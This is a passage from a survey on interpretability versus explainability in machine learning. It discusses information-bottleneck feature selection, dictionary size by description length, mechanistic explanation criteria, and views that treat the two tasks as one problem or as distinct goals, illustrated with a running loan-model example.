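The right-hand side is a form of Fisher information that depends on how steeply f changes with each input and how much the inputs vary in the data. If a loan model is very sensitive to an applicant's age but all the bank's applicants are about 30, age contributes little. Gat and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier sampling-based methods on images, text and audio. A high score shows that an input makes the output vary, but not whether it raises or lowers the output.

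### Charging for each input in bits

Selecting whole entries is a coarse way to keep an account short. A loan model might need only whether an applicant's income is above a certain level, which takes at most one bit, rather than the exact figure. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with Full Complexity by Constraining Feature Information*, let a model use part of the information in an entry and penalise it for each bit it uses.

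In their method, the distributed information bottleneck, each entry xᵢ passes through its own encoder, which turns it into a noisy message uᵢ. A prediction network sees only the messages, and training minimises

β Σᵢ D(p(uᵢ|xᵢ) ‖ r(uᵢ)) − E[log q(y|u)].

Here q is the prediction, and r is a fixed bell curve. If a message follows r whatever the entry contains, it reveals nothing about the entry. The message's divergence from r, averaged over the data, is an upper bound on the information it carries. β sets how heavily training penalizes that information. Murphy and Bassett start training with β near zero and raise it until the model uses no information, so one training run produces a series of models that use less and less information.

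Because each encoder receives only one entry, no encoder can compute the output and pass it on. The same restriction prevents anyone from explaining the AND model with its own output. The ordinary information bottleneck doesn't have this restriction, and Murphy and Bassett object that the information it extracts can be any black-box function of the input. In their version, only the prediction network can combine the entries, and it may be as complicated as the data require.

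One of their tests predicts how many bikes people will rent from 12 facts about the date, time and weather. To find out what a message conveys, they compare the messages that different values of an entry produce. If Monday and Tuesday produce the same distribution of messages, the prediction network cannot tell the two days apart. As the model receives more information, it draws finer distinctions:

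| Total bits about the inputs | What the model distinguishes |
|---|---|
| 2 | commuting times, the middle of the night and all other hours; some difference between hot and cold |
| 4 | also working days from other days, and the morning commute from the evening one |
| 8 to 16 | also almost everything the hour can reveal, finer differences in temperature, and winter from the warmer seasons |

With four bits, the model predicts about as well as a neural additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each entry and has a typical error of 99.9 rentals. With almost no penalty on information, the method's error falls to 38.0, against 36.2 for the best unrestricted model in the comparison. On other datasets, the method scored best at predicting wine quality and at predicting deaths in one intensive-care dataset, but several other methods beat it on a second intensive-care dataset and on a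 large set of search results.

The table shows which distinctions the model draws, but not how it uses them. Murphy and Bassett write that they are "unable to say how this information was used for prediction". An applicant could learn that a loan model separates incomes above and below $30,000 without learning which side counted against her. The encoder-decoder argument implies that someone could find this out by running the model and recording its output for each combination of messages. A person could read through the outputs for four bits, which amount to about 16 equally likely combinations, but 16 bits amount to more than 65,000.

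Murphy and Bassett's model also learns to predict recorded outcomes, such as actual bike rentals. Their method produces a new model that people can partly understand from the start, but it does not explain a model that a bank already uses. An auditor could train the new model to imitate the bank's, but would then have to check how closely their predictions match.

### Choosing a dictionary by its length

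L2X and the distributed information bottleneck treat a model's internal activations as irrelevant. Sparse autoencoders look for features there, and researchers have to decide how large a dictionary to train and how many of its entries may be active at once. *Interpretability as Compression* proposes making both choices by description length. If L₀ entries are active out of D, and each coefficient takes B bits, then one set of activations takes at most about

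L₀ (B + log₂ D) bits,

since the sender must state each coefficient and say which entry it belongs to. The distribution here is the dataset that produced the activations. As in the encoder-decoder score, the length of the dictionary itself counts only once.

The paper applies this formula to OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2. An existing autoencoder for one of its layers has a dictionary of 25,000 entries, about 65 of which are active for each token (a word or part of a word). With seven bits per coefficient, the message takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead contain one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one entry would be active, but identifying it would take many bits.

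The paper lists this last figure as 13,993 bits, but its formula gives about 2,006. The larger number seems to come from multiplying two quantities that should have been added. The autoencoder's message is the shortest with either figure. However, the comparison is somewhat biased towards the autoencoder, because it captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the paper treats the other two codes as lossless.

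The researchers trained autoencoders of many sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. Small dictionaries with many active entries contained dots and fragments. Very large ones with few active entries contained what looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. The dictionary with the shortest description contained pen strokes that could belong to several digits. Strokes are plausible features for digits, but that judgement is based on looking at samples, and nobody tested whether strokes helped people predict or explain anything.

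Description length also makes the best dictionary depend on which properties occur together. Suppose a network represents late payments with one direction in its activations and high debt with another, and adds the two when an applicant has both. A dictionary could contain just these two directions, or it could contain three entries, for late payments alone, high debt alone, and both together. The three-entry dictionary always has fewer active entries on average, so anyone who only counts active entries will prefer it.

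Counting bits can reverse that preference. Suppose 10% of applicants have late payments and 10% have high debt. If the two are unrelated, 1% of applicants have both, and a two-entry dictionary takes 0.938 bits per applicant against 0.954 for three entries. If 8% have both, the two-entry dictionary still takes 0.938 bits, but three entries take only 0.685. The best dictionary for the same network therefore has a separate feature for people with both problems in the second case but not the first. The one-problem view predicts this kind of dependence on data.

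A short description can still be unreadable, as a compressed file is when opened in a text editor. The paper therefore adds a requirement, which it calls independent additivity, that the explanation of several active entries should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. A dictionary of 25,000 entries has more than 312 million pairs, too many for people to study how each pair interacts. The requirement reflects the limits of human memory, which a count of bits does not measure. It is one way to agree in advance on which encoders and decoders to accept.

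### Explaining a feature by the images it favours

To work out what a dictionary entry stands for in an image model, people usually look at the dataset images that activate it most, or generate an image that maximises its activation. Generated images often contain patterns that no photograph would.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose that explaining a feature means saying how it reshapes the distribution of natural images. Let p be that distribution and s(x) the feature's activation for image x. They look for a new distribution q that minimises D(q‖p) while keeping the average activation at or above a chosen level m. The solution reweights every image according to its activation:

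q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x)),

where β is just large enough to reach m. The alternative is a threshold, which discards every image below a certain activation and leaves the others in their original proportions. A feature with only three possible activations is enough to compare the two:

| | Natural images | Threshold | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation 0 | 90% | 0% | 29% |
| Activation 1 | 9% | 90% | 32% |
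| Activation 2 | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| Average activation | 0.11 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Divergence from natural images | 0 bits | 3.32 bits | 2.17 bits |

Reweighting stays closer to natural images than a threshold with the same average activation, and Zhou and colleagues prove that it is never farther from them. This follows almost immediately from the definition, because reweighting is defined as the best of a set of candidates that includes the threshold distribution. They also point out that a threshold tends to select images that barely pass it, and that moving it slightly can change which images a person sees.

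They treat high average activation as faithfulness and closeness to natural images as interpretability, and both choices are debatable. In the table, 29% of the reweighted images do not activate the feature at all, so a person who saw four reweighted images at random could easily draw the wrong conclusion. A higher target would make images that don't activate the feature rarer but increase the divergence.

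Zhou and colleagues draw samples from q with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, they also push the image in the direction that raises the feature's activation. They tested this method on DINOv3, a large vision model, using features from a transcoder (a variant of the sparse autoencoder) trained on ImageNet photographs. They compared it with MACO, which generates images that maximise activation, and DiffExplainer, which searches for text prompts that make an image generator produce images that activate the feature.

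For each of 100 features, four people and two AI models looked at four images from each method, without knowing which method made them. They wrote down what the images had in common and rated how clear it was on a scale from 1 to 4. The human raters gave the new method 2.92 on average, against 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. The raters' descriptions also agreed with one another slightly more for the new method.

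This is good evidence that people find the images easier to describe, but weaker evidence that the descriptions are right, since the raters did not have to predict which new images would activate the feature. The main comparison also leaves out ratings for the simplest alternative, showing people the four real photographs that activate the feature most.

In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues added a second goal, a high score for matching a fixed piece of text. As the text score rose from 4 to 41, the images changed completely, but the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18. They take this as a warning against mixing outside goals into the explanation of an internal feature. Very different images can therefore activate the same feature about equally strongly, so people who want a single explanation also have to specify a reference distribution. They recommend natural images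 for models trained on natural images, but concede that this choice may hide evidence that the model relies on but that looks unnatural to people.

This method takes its features from the transcoder and then looks for explanations, so it does not optimise the two together. But, like the one-problem view, it assumes that an explanation is relative to a distribution.

### Features at more than one scale

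Larger dictionaries tend to divide features more finely. An entry for scientists may split into separate entries for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, and neither dictionary is obviously correct. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should treat the level of detail as part of the problem, and they borrow renormalisation, a framework from physics. A physicist who uses it averages out details below some resolution, then adjusts what remains so that it still predicts the same large-scale measurements. Repeating this gives a series of increasingly coarse theories of the same system.

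For a neural network, the procedure would start with a set of features, a measure of scale, a behaviour to preserve and an acceptable error. It should return a smaller set, ranked by how much each feature affects the behaviour, and a bound on the effect of the discarded features. Ideally, the bound would guarantee that no change to the discarded features alone could alter the behaviour by more than a stated amount. A small average error over a data distribution does not guarantee this, because the error could still be large on rare inputs, which may matter most to the auditor of a safety-critical system.

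Greenspan and colleagues propose a research programme and report no experiments of their own. They want researchers to develop a toy model in which a network learns features at several scales, and then a general tool that extracts such features from real networks. They hope the tool will improve on sparse autoencoders, which can produce different dictionaries in different training runs. They say the programme could fail if researchers pick a measure of scale that the network does not follow, or discard a feature that looks negligible at a coarse scale but decisively affects large-scale behaviour.

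Some of their optimism comes from an earlier result about physical systems. In *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues study statistical systems described by a field theory. They show analytically, and confirm numerically, that the variables the information bottleneck keeps correspond to the quantities that renormalisation ranks as most relevant, roughly those whose correlations fade most slowly with distance. In this setting, a procedure that only compresses data recovers the quantities physicists already use in their explanations, which is close to what people who hold the one-problem view would hope for in general.

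The result does not automatically carry over to neural networks. Physical systems have a natural notion of distance, which determines what counts as a large-scale property, but researchers have not agreed on an equivalent for networks. Greenspan and colleagues expect "a rich analogy rather than a strict correspondence". As a warning, they cite Mehta and Schwab, who argued in 2014 that restricted Boltzmann machines, an early type of neural network, carry out a form of renormalisation. Later researchers found that, without further assumptions, the representations these networks learn do not always capture the large-scale features that physicists look for.

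### What an applicant and an auditor would get

L2X, the distributed information bottleneck and description-length selection each use one objective to find features together with at least part of an explanation. When L2X picks ten words from a review, those words are both the features it finds and the explanation it gives. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary and active entries likewise serve as features and explanation for a layer's activations. These methods support the one-problem view when people have already agreed on a distribution and on which features to allow.

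These methods may not satisfy either the applicant or the auditor. If applicants had high debt exactly when they had late payments, L2X could select the refused applicant's debt as the explanation even though the model ignores it, and paying it off would not get her the loan. The auditor wants to know how the model reaches its decisions, but neither L2X nor Murphy and Bassett's method would show its internal steps. A sparse autoencoder would compactly describe what one layer contains, but the auditor would still have to find out what later layers do with it.

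## The case that they are distinct goals

People who hold the distinct-goals view doubt that an account of the loan model's decisions alone could tell the auditor how the model reaches them. In their arguments about content, they claim that even the best explanation of a model's outputs leaves out something you would know if you understood its features and workings. In their arguments about purpose, they point out that people want explanations and interpretations for different reasons. A proof that explanations and interpretations contain the same information could refute an argument about content but not one about purpose, because it would have no bearing on why people want each of them.

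### Explanations added to opaque models

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models that are understandable by design, instead of building opaque models and explaining them afterwards. She treats such an after-the-fact explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the outputs of the first. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, report her complaint that these explanations leave out too much to show how the opaque model works.

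Her central argument is a dilemma. If the added explanation matched the model on every input, the bank could make its decisions with the explanation and discard the model. If it doesn't match on some inputs, it is wrong about them, and nobody can tell which ones from the explanation alone.

An imperfect explanation can mislead people even about decisions it predicts correctly. In the table of 100 applicants, the rule "refuse everyone with high debt" agrees with the loan model on 80, although the model does not use debt. Forty of the refused applicants have both high debt and late payments. The rule predicts their refusals, but anyone who relies on it will give them the wrong reason.

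The claim that a perfect explanation would make the model unnecessary is less well supported. Physicists sometimes start with a simulation built on well-understood laws and train a neural network to imitate it, as Gambhir and colleagues describe. If the network imitates the simulation well, the simulation accounts for its outputs. The physicists still need the network because it makes predictions with much less computation. This reverses Rudin's case, since the understandable model came first, but it shows that an opaque model can be worth keeping when speed matters.

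Another difficulty is Suzuki and Wang's result that a perfect explanation of a model that predicts a complex environment well has to be long. The bank might therefore replace its opaque model with an explanation that nobody can read either. Rudin's argument also covers only explanations that produce outputs of their own, which excludes the ten words that L2X picks from a film review, since they cannot classify the next review.

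Someone who holds the one-problem view can accept most of this argument. If a perfect, readable explanation is itself an understandable model, then explaining and interpreting converge as explanations improve, and the remaining difference is when people do the work. Gambhir and colleagues make this distinction in timing, separating designing a model to be understandable from analysing it after training, and apply it to both interpretability and explainability. *Beyond Explainability*, an American Physical Society talk abstract, instead associates explainability with analysing a trained model and interpretability with design.

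This reply is incomplete because a replacement that matches every output may still compute those outputs by different steps. The bank's engineers could then understand the replacement perfectly without knowing how the original worked. Rudin's practical advice also still holds, since a bank that can get equal accuracy from an understandable model has little reason to risk giving applicants the wrong reasons.

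### Knowing the formula without knowing why it works

Gambhir and colleagues treat interpretability as a relation between a person and a model's structure, and explainability as a relation between the model and what scientists already know about the subject it models.

In *Interpreting "Interpretability" In ML and Physics*, a talk that preceded the paper, Gambhir (2025) compares Newton's law of gravitation with a neural network, both fitted to astronomical data. Anyone who knows Newton's law can say what happens to the force when a mass doubles, without calculating anything, and can see from the law's form that closed orbits are possible. To answer the same questions about the network, they would have to run it and hope that the pattern they found was general. Gambhir uses "explainability" for a further step, which is comparing the interpreted law with earlier knowledge, such as Galileo's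 finding that gravity is proportional to mass.

Physicists often have formulas they can interpret but not explain. Astronomers, for example, use formulas to describe how the density of a dark-matter halo, the cloud of unseen matter around a galaxy, changes with distance from its centre. They often calibrate the parameters to simulations, and they know how each one affects the curve. But Gambhir and colleagues point out that nobody can explain why the curve has that shape, or why similar patterns recur across simulated halos. The paper therefore counts these formulas as interpretable but not explainable.

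Their more extreme example, which the paper calls maximally unexplainable, is a lookup table that stores the correct output for every training example. The talk classes such tables as interpretable but not explainable. The procedure is easy to follow, since the table returns the value stored for an input. However, the table makes no predictions about new inputs and gives physicists no general pattern to compare with known laws.

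The lookup table separates the two properties less cleanly than the halo formula. Gambhir and colleagues liken interpretability to description length, and a table of unrelated values has no description much shorter than itself. By that measure a large table is hard to interpret, even though one sentence is enough to state how it works. A supporter of the one-problem view could add that such a table has neither a short explanation nor any features worth naming. If the stored values followed a simple rule, such as refusal for late payments, stating that rule would supply both.

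Under the heading "Rare in Physics?", the 2025 talk listed possible examples of the reverse, explainability without interpretability, including difficult mathematical functions and networks that imitate other models. The 2026 paper generally rules such cases out. It considers a prediction from quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks, calculated to such a high order of approximation that the integrals are almost impossible to solve. Physicists can still work out how the prediction changes with the strength of the force, and the paper counts this as partial interpretation. So these physicists insist that the two properties are distinct, but do not think they are independent.

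The best reply from the one-problem view is that the halo example changes what needs explaining. Anyone can explain the formula's outputs by working through the formula, but astronomers lack an explanation of the halos themselves. The one-problem view concerns explanations of models, and a model can be fully explained while its subject remains unexplained.

Part of the argument survives this reply, because relating a model to existing knowledge requires information that the model and its data may not contain. Gambhir and colleagues imagine a program that searches for formulas and finds

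V(r) = −GMm/r + α/r³

in gravitational data. The first term is Newton's, and the second is new. A physicist working before the 1920s could blame the program's measure of simplicity, trust the model less, or conclude that Newton's theory was incomplete. The formula has the same description length whichever conclusion she draws, so minimising bits would not choose for her. This is an argument about content, but the extra content comes from physics and not from inside the model.

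Their claim that interpretability does not depend on data is harder to defend for neural networks. They say that interpretability concerns mainly a model's form and not the values of its parameters, though they allow that special values, such as zero, can make a model simpler. Kästner and Crook are interested in almost the opposite. Programmers already know a network's architecture, because they chose it, and want to discover the structure that the network acquired in training. Two loan networks with identical architectures could differ only in the parameter values they learned from data, yet one could use late payments and the other debt.

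### What a mechanistic explanation must contain

Mechanistic interpretability research explains neural networks through their internal causes. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require such explanations to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable, a standard that an account of outputs alone cannot meet. The table applies these requirements to the statement "the model refuses applicants with late payments".

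| Requirement | Meaning | Does the statement meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It explains the network itself, not a larger product that adds tools, prompts or rules for choosing among outputs. | Yes, if the decisions come directly from the network. |
| Ontic | The things it mentions are real and not just convenient fictions. | Only in part. Late payments are real, but they are facts about applicants and not parts of the network. |
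| Causal-mechanistic | It follows a continuous chain of causes from input to output, without gaps. | No. It mentions only the two ends of the chain. |
| Falsifiable | Some possible observation could show that it is false. | Yes. One approved applicant with late payments would be enough. |

The causal-mechanistic requirement is the main requirement that excludes behavioural accounts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate it with a metal rod that expands when heated. One account cites the general law that all metals expand when heated. Another describes how the expansion happens, with the rod's atoms vibrating more strongly and moving farther apart on average. The statement about late payments resembles the general law.

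Experiments on inputs improve a behavioural account but do not make it mechanistic. When the auditor changes the late-payments entry and the decision reverses, she learns that late payments cause refusals, but she still doesn't know how the model gets from that entry to a refusal.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. To be explanatorily faithful, it must also predict the model's activations at each layer, for inputs from a stated data distribution. For example, a program that computes 2 × (3 + 4) and one that computes (2 × 3) + (2 × 4) both output 14, but the first produces 7 as an intermediate value and the second produces 6 and 8. Each program would be a behaviourally faithful explanation of the other, but not an explanatorily faithful one.

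Following Jacqueline Harding, they also say that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. Suppose one layer of the loan model records each applicant's postcode, but no later layer uses it. The layer has high mutual information with the postcode but doesn't represent it in this sense. To test for misrepresentation, the auditor could copy the activations that record late payments from the run of an applicant with late payments into the run of one without. If those activations represent late payments, the model should become more likely to treat the second applicant as a late payer.

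Some of the dispute comes from an ambiguity in the word "feature". In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers use it both for a property of the input and for the part of the network that encodes the property. Philosophers call the property the content of a representation and the part that encodes it the vehicle. For example, late payments are a content, and a direction in a layer's activations that encodes them is a vehicle. An account of the loan model's outputs may correctly identify the content without locating the vehicle. If interpreting a model includes finding its vehicles, even a perfect account of its behaviour is an incomplete interpretation.

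Supporters of the one-problem view can respond by requiring an account to cover more. They can record every activation along with the final output and look for the shortest account that predicts the whole record. An account that skips the intermediate steps will then lose bits, so the best explanation must include them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition helps with this reply, since it also measures faithfulness over a data distribution.

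The reply works only by changing the task from explaining the outputs to explaining all the activations. This implies that an explanation of the outputs alone can omit what the auditor wants to know. Even a perfect prediction of the activations might not be enough, because two units could have equal activations for every applicant while only one of them affects the decision. The auditor would have to intervene on the units to tell them apart. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want an explanation to match the model's causal structure at each stage.

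Ayonrinde and Jaburi are nevertheless closer to the one-problem view than their criteria suggest. They think a network's internal mechanisms are implicit explanations of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. They also connect understanding with compression, though they deny that every compressed description helps people understand. Their criteria separate explanations that reveal a mechanism from those that merely fit the network's outputs, but do not assign explaining and interpreting to separate fields.

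They also accept that the best explanation depends on which concepts a person already has and what she wants to do with it, including how much precision she needs. Williams and colleagues similarly reject the assumption that every network has one true decomposition into parts. If they are right, people who agree on the mechanistic standard could still choose different explanations of the same loan model.

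### Explaining a system through its parts

Kästner and Crook do not want to separate explaining from interpreting either. They want researchers to make AI systems explainable by investigating their mechanisms, much as biologists investigate organisms. They criticise what they call the divide-and-conquer strategy of developing separate methods for separate situations. For example, LIME fits a simple weighted sum to a model's outputs around one input to show which features mattered there. Counterfactual explanations identify changes to a rejected application that would have led to approval. Kästner and Crook agree that both are useful but doubt that results from such methods can be combined into an understanding of the whole system.

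Kästner and Crook's example of what these methods miss is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that nobody could have foreseen this from ordinary reliability tests. Highlighting the label in the image would show that it mattered, but not why CLIP relied on it. When researchers investigated the network itself, they found neurons that respond to both images and text. This made the mistake easy to explain and helped people predict what CLIP would do with other labelled objects.

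Chris Olah and his colleagues investigated how InceptionV1, an image classifier, detects curves. They generated images that strongly activated individual neurons, grouped the neurons by what they seemed to detect, and traced the connections between them back to the input. The circuit they found spans five early layers and contains about 50,000 parameters. Some of its neurons detect short edges, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the last ones combine those into full curves.

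The researchers then tried to disprove their claim. The supposed curve detectors might have been responding to a few familiar curved objects, so the researchers showed them artificial curves with different colours and fills, and the neurons still responded. The researchers also built a curve detector by setting the weights of a new network by hand, according to their account of the original. Its responses were very similar to those of InceptionV1.

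The hand-built detector is strong evidence that the researchers understood this circuit. It also fits the one-problem view, since the same short account describes the features and how the network combines them, and predicts the circuit's responses. But the researchers found that account by examining weights and activations, and the example doesn't show that someone who saw only InceptionV1's classifications could have found it. The example also covers only one function in the early layers of one network, and Kästner and Crook treat it as a proof of principle.

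If CLIP's testers had included apples with misleading labels, a good account of the outputs would have mentioned the labels. A supporter of the one-problem view might therefore say that the testers used the wrong population, but to choose a better one, the testers would first have had to think of labelled apples. Kästner and Crook argue that testing every kind of input is often infeasible, and that people who know how a system's parts work together can anticipate its behaviour on untried inputs. The argument for equivalence assumes a known distribution of inputs, but people responsible for safety often don't know what inputs a system will receive.

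The strength of Kästner and Crook's case depends on whether researchers can explain large systems mechanistically. Critics object that a model such as GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, is too complex to explain this way. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers need not study the parameters one by one, because recurring patterns simplify the task. They also hope that researchers can automate some of the work and apply findings from one model to others. They admit that such research is expensive, may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high, and will not predict every effect of using a model in society. They consider it an empirical question how far people can divide a particular network into understandable parts.

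### Applicants, regulators and engineers

People also need different things from an account of the same loan model. A refused applicant may want to know that the bank would have approved her without her late payments. A regulator may want to know when the model is unreliable and whether someone can stop it. Kästner and Crook quote the European Union's AI Act, which says that people overseeing high-risk systems should understand the systems' capacities and limitations, monitor them and be able to intervene. An engineer repairing the model needs to know which parameters to change and what else those changes would affect.

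Williams and colleagues similarly distinguish explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists, and they place mechanistic interpretability in the second group. Kästner and Crook build this difference into their definition of opacity. They call a system opaque to someone who does not know the elements that matter for her aims, so a bank's model can be opaque to its engineers but clear enough for an applicant.

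These observations show that people have different purposes, but not that they always need different information. FICO's list of weights can help an applicant understand her score and help an auditor check the model. The one-problem view is compatible with this, because it requires only that the answers coincide.

Some purposes do require particular content. The engineer cannot edit the network without knowing where its features are, and she can't learn that from a list of reasons for past refusals. If the bank asks her to find the relevant parameters, the claim that she needs more than an account of the outputs becomes one about content, and evidence or a proof could refute it. For example, she might be able to correct the refusals without knowing where the features are, by retraining the model on better data, as Bob does in Casper's parable.

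Krishnan, in an objection that Casper quotes, argues that researchers should start from the aim that interpretability serves. For instance, a regulator who wants to know whether a bank discriminates could compare its decisions for similar applicants from different groups. She might get her answer without deciding what interpretability is or whether it differs from explainability.

Gambhir, who is himself working to define the terms, gives similar advice. In his talk, he tells physicists to decide, before interpreting a model, what they will do if the result matches their expectations and what they will do if it doesn't. Otherwise, they may trust the model more when it agrees with them and dismiss it when it disagrees. He also asks whether they need the interpretation at all.

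Krishnan's objection is a good reason not to treat "interpretability" or "explainability" as the name of a goal that everyone shares. It applies equally to the one-problem and distinct-goals views, since a proof that two tasks are equivalent is of little use to someone who needs neither. But stating the further aim does not always settle the disagreement. Kästner and Crook count scientific understanding among the reasons to study mechanisms. A scientist who wants to know how a network detects curves may have no further aim, and she still has to find out whether an account of the network's outputs would be enough.

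## Views between the two

Several authors hold that explaining a model and interpreting it are different tasks, but that people who do one should not ignore the other. They disagree about what connects the tasks, and some come much closer than others to the one-problem view.

### Complements with different defects

Benjamin Leblanc's *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* ties interpretability to a person's ability to understand a model's decision process from the model alone. Explanations reveal otherwise hidden information about that process, usually by simplifying the model. Leblanc rejects treating interpretability and explainability as substitutes because each has defects that the other reduces. He wants researchers to work on both at once by explaining models that are already interpretable.

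| Defect | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| **Explaining an opaque model** | **Make the model interpretable too** |
| People have to take the explanation on trust. | They can check it against the model. |
| The recipient may misunderstand what the explainer meant. | Both can refer to the model. |
| The explanation is wrong, because it simplifies. | A simpler model needs less simplification. |
| The explanation raises new questions, such as how the model used the inputs it highlights. | The model itself shows how. |
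| **Leaving an interpretable model unexplained** | **Explain the model too** |
| The model does not reveal everything, such as which training examples influenced it most. | Explanation methods can compute some of this. |
| People judge interpretability subjectively. | Computed statistics give them something to agree on. |
| Keeping a model simple can make training harder. | Explanation methods can help choose which inputs to keep. |
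| Understanding a model does not guarantee that it is fair or reliable. | Explanation methods can measure fairness and reliability. |

In one of his examples of why trust is a problem, researchers trained two networks on images of handwritten digits, one with the correct labels and one with random labels. A method that highlights important pixels gave similar pictures for both, so anyone who saw only the pictures might have thought both networks had learned the shape of a zero.

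Leblanc supports most of the remedies by argument and calls for experiments to test the benefits. He does cite one finding, which is that methods for ranking inputs disagree less when a model has fewer inputs. His claim that explanations are necessarily wrong is too strong, since the explanation "refuses everyone with late payments" describes the loan model exactly.

Some of the gaps he finds in interpretability close once people have the data as well as the model. The loan model's rule alone does not show that the bank refuses applicants with high debt far more often than those with low debt, which a regulator would want to know if high debt were more common in one ethnic group. She can work it out from the rule and the table of 100 applicants, and the one-problem view assumes she has both.

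Even then, the model's training history remains hidden. Leblanc's example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look very different when plotted but produce almost the same regression line. Nobody can tell from the line which dataset produced it. The one-problem view is only about what a model does, so this hidden history does not count against it.

### What "duality" means

Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, use "duality" to mean a contrast. They call explainable and interpretable AI "distinct concepts" and describe a "chasm" between explaining black boxes and adopting interpretable models. The word might suggest equivalence to some readers because a duality in mathematics often lets people translate statements about one kind of object into statements about another.

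In one account, explainability covers why a model made a choice, and interpretability covers how. The account soon departs from this distinction by saying that interpretability reveals the rationale for a model's decisions. It also describes the two as complementary. The engineers of a self-driving car might need interpretability to improve the system, while regulators and passengers need explanations to trust it.

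Garouani and colleagues tested hybrid models, which are neural networks given explicit rules. One task was to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained a decision tree on the data and extracted rules from it, for example that married people above a certain level of education earn more than $50,000. They then built the rules into a small network and trained it as usual. The other task was to find the boundaries between the parts of a DNA sequence that cells keep and the parts they discard, using rules written by human experts.

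| Training data and rules | Accuracy on income | Accuracy on DNA |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the data, no rules | 85.52% | 94.37% |
| 70%, correct rules | 85.85% | 94.65% |
| 70%, wrong rules | 84.13% | 92.42% |
| 30%, no rules | 83.62% | 91.62% |
| 30%, correct rules | 85.07% | 93.04% |

Correct rules raised accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points when training data were scarce, but by only about 0.3 points when data were plentiful. Garouani and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between runs, so the smaller gains may be noise.

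They then applied SHAP, an explanation method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs, to the income networks. The network with rules relied more on inputs the rules mention, such as education and marital status. They take this as evidence that the rules made the network more dependable and interpretable, but nobody tested whether people understood it better.

The results with wrong rules also cast doubt on their claim that building in rules removes the need for explanations. A network given wrong rules still classified 84% of people correctly. If the rules were wrong about many people, the network must have learned to override them, and the rules would mislead anyone who relied on them to understand the network. An explanation method could help detect this, which supports the claim that the two approaches are complementary.

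Garouani and colleagues also cite a study in which Andrew Bell and colleagues measured how well people could anticipate a model's output and identify its key inputs. Bell's team found that models usually classed as interpretable had no inherent advantage over black boxes. A simple model may therefore be less useful for checking explanations than Leblanc assumes.

### Sorting questions by what explains what

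Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, treats explainable AI as part of interpretability and divides the field by the questions people ask. He distinguishes five parts of machine learning. S is the system in the world, such as borrowers and their repayments, and D is a dataset sampled from it. F is the function from inputs to outputs, M is the model that computes F, and O is the procedure that trains M. He classifies an explanation by which parts explain which, and draws an arrow from the parts that do the explaining to the part they explain.

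| Type | Example for the loan model |
|---|---|
| M → ŷ | What in the network led to this refusal, ŷ? |
| {D′, F} → F | What can an outsider learn about the bank's decisions by submitting new applications, D′? |
| {M, O} → F | Why did training this network produce this pattern of decisions? |
| F → S | What can the bank learn about borrowers from the model's predictions? |

Räz argues that an applicant who never asks how the network works may still need facts about its workings to understand why it refused her, so M and O may still belong before the arrow. People sometimes make the mistake of saying that refused applicants have no interest in a model's inner workings because they ask only about their own refusals.

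Two questions of different types can still have the same answer, so the classification does not refute the one-problem view. Räz describes a case where one answer covers many questions. A full description of F answers every question about which changes to an application would have reversed the decision, as long as a person can understand it. If F is too complex, people have to rely on particular cases. He does not propose a similar way to get from F to M.

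He defines interpretability as understanding properties of models, "possibly relative to some particular dataset". The dataset is therefore optional, whereas in the one-problem view every explanation needs a stated population. He expects the field to end up with several kinds of explanation, but hopes for a limited set of reasonable questions, each with a limited set of acceptable answers.

### Translating before or after reasoning

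A definition by Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, comes much closer to joining the two tasks. Let m be the model, h the user's own way of reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's variables into terms the user understands. The model is interpretable to that user if

h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x)) for every possible input x.

The user can translate the input and then reason about it, or let the model compute its output and then translate that. Mathematicians say the diagram of these two routes commutes if both always give the same result.

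The paper's example is a model with two binary inputs and a binary output. The user translates X₁ as "one", X₂ as "red" and the output as "even".

| Object | X₁ ("one") | X₂ ("red") | Output ("even") |
|---|---|---|---|
| a red zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a zero in another colour | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a one that is not red | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the zero that isn't red, the model turns (0, 0) into 1, which the user translates as "even". If the user translates (0, 0) first, it becomes "not one, not red". Knowing that the digits are all zeros and ones, the user concludes that the object is a zero and therefore even, which is the same answer.

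The definition tests whether the user can predict the model, not whether the model is right. Given a green three, the model would again have the inputs (0, 0), and both routes would lead to "even".

Interpretability in this sense is always relative to a user. Barbiero and colleagues say that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and a suitable h, but that not every user can easily understand every interpretable function. They also call a model partially interpretable if the two routes agree for only some inputs.

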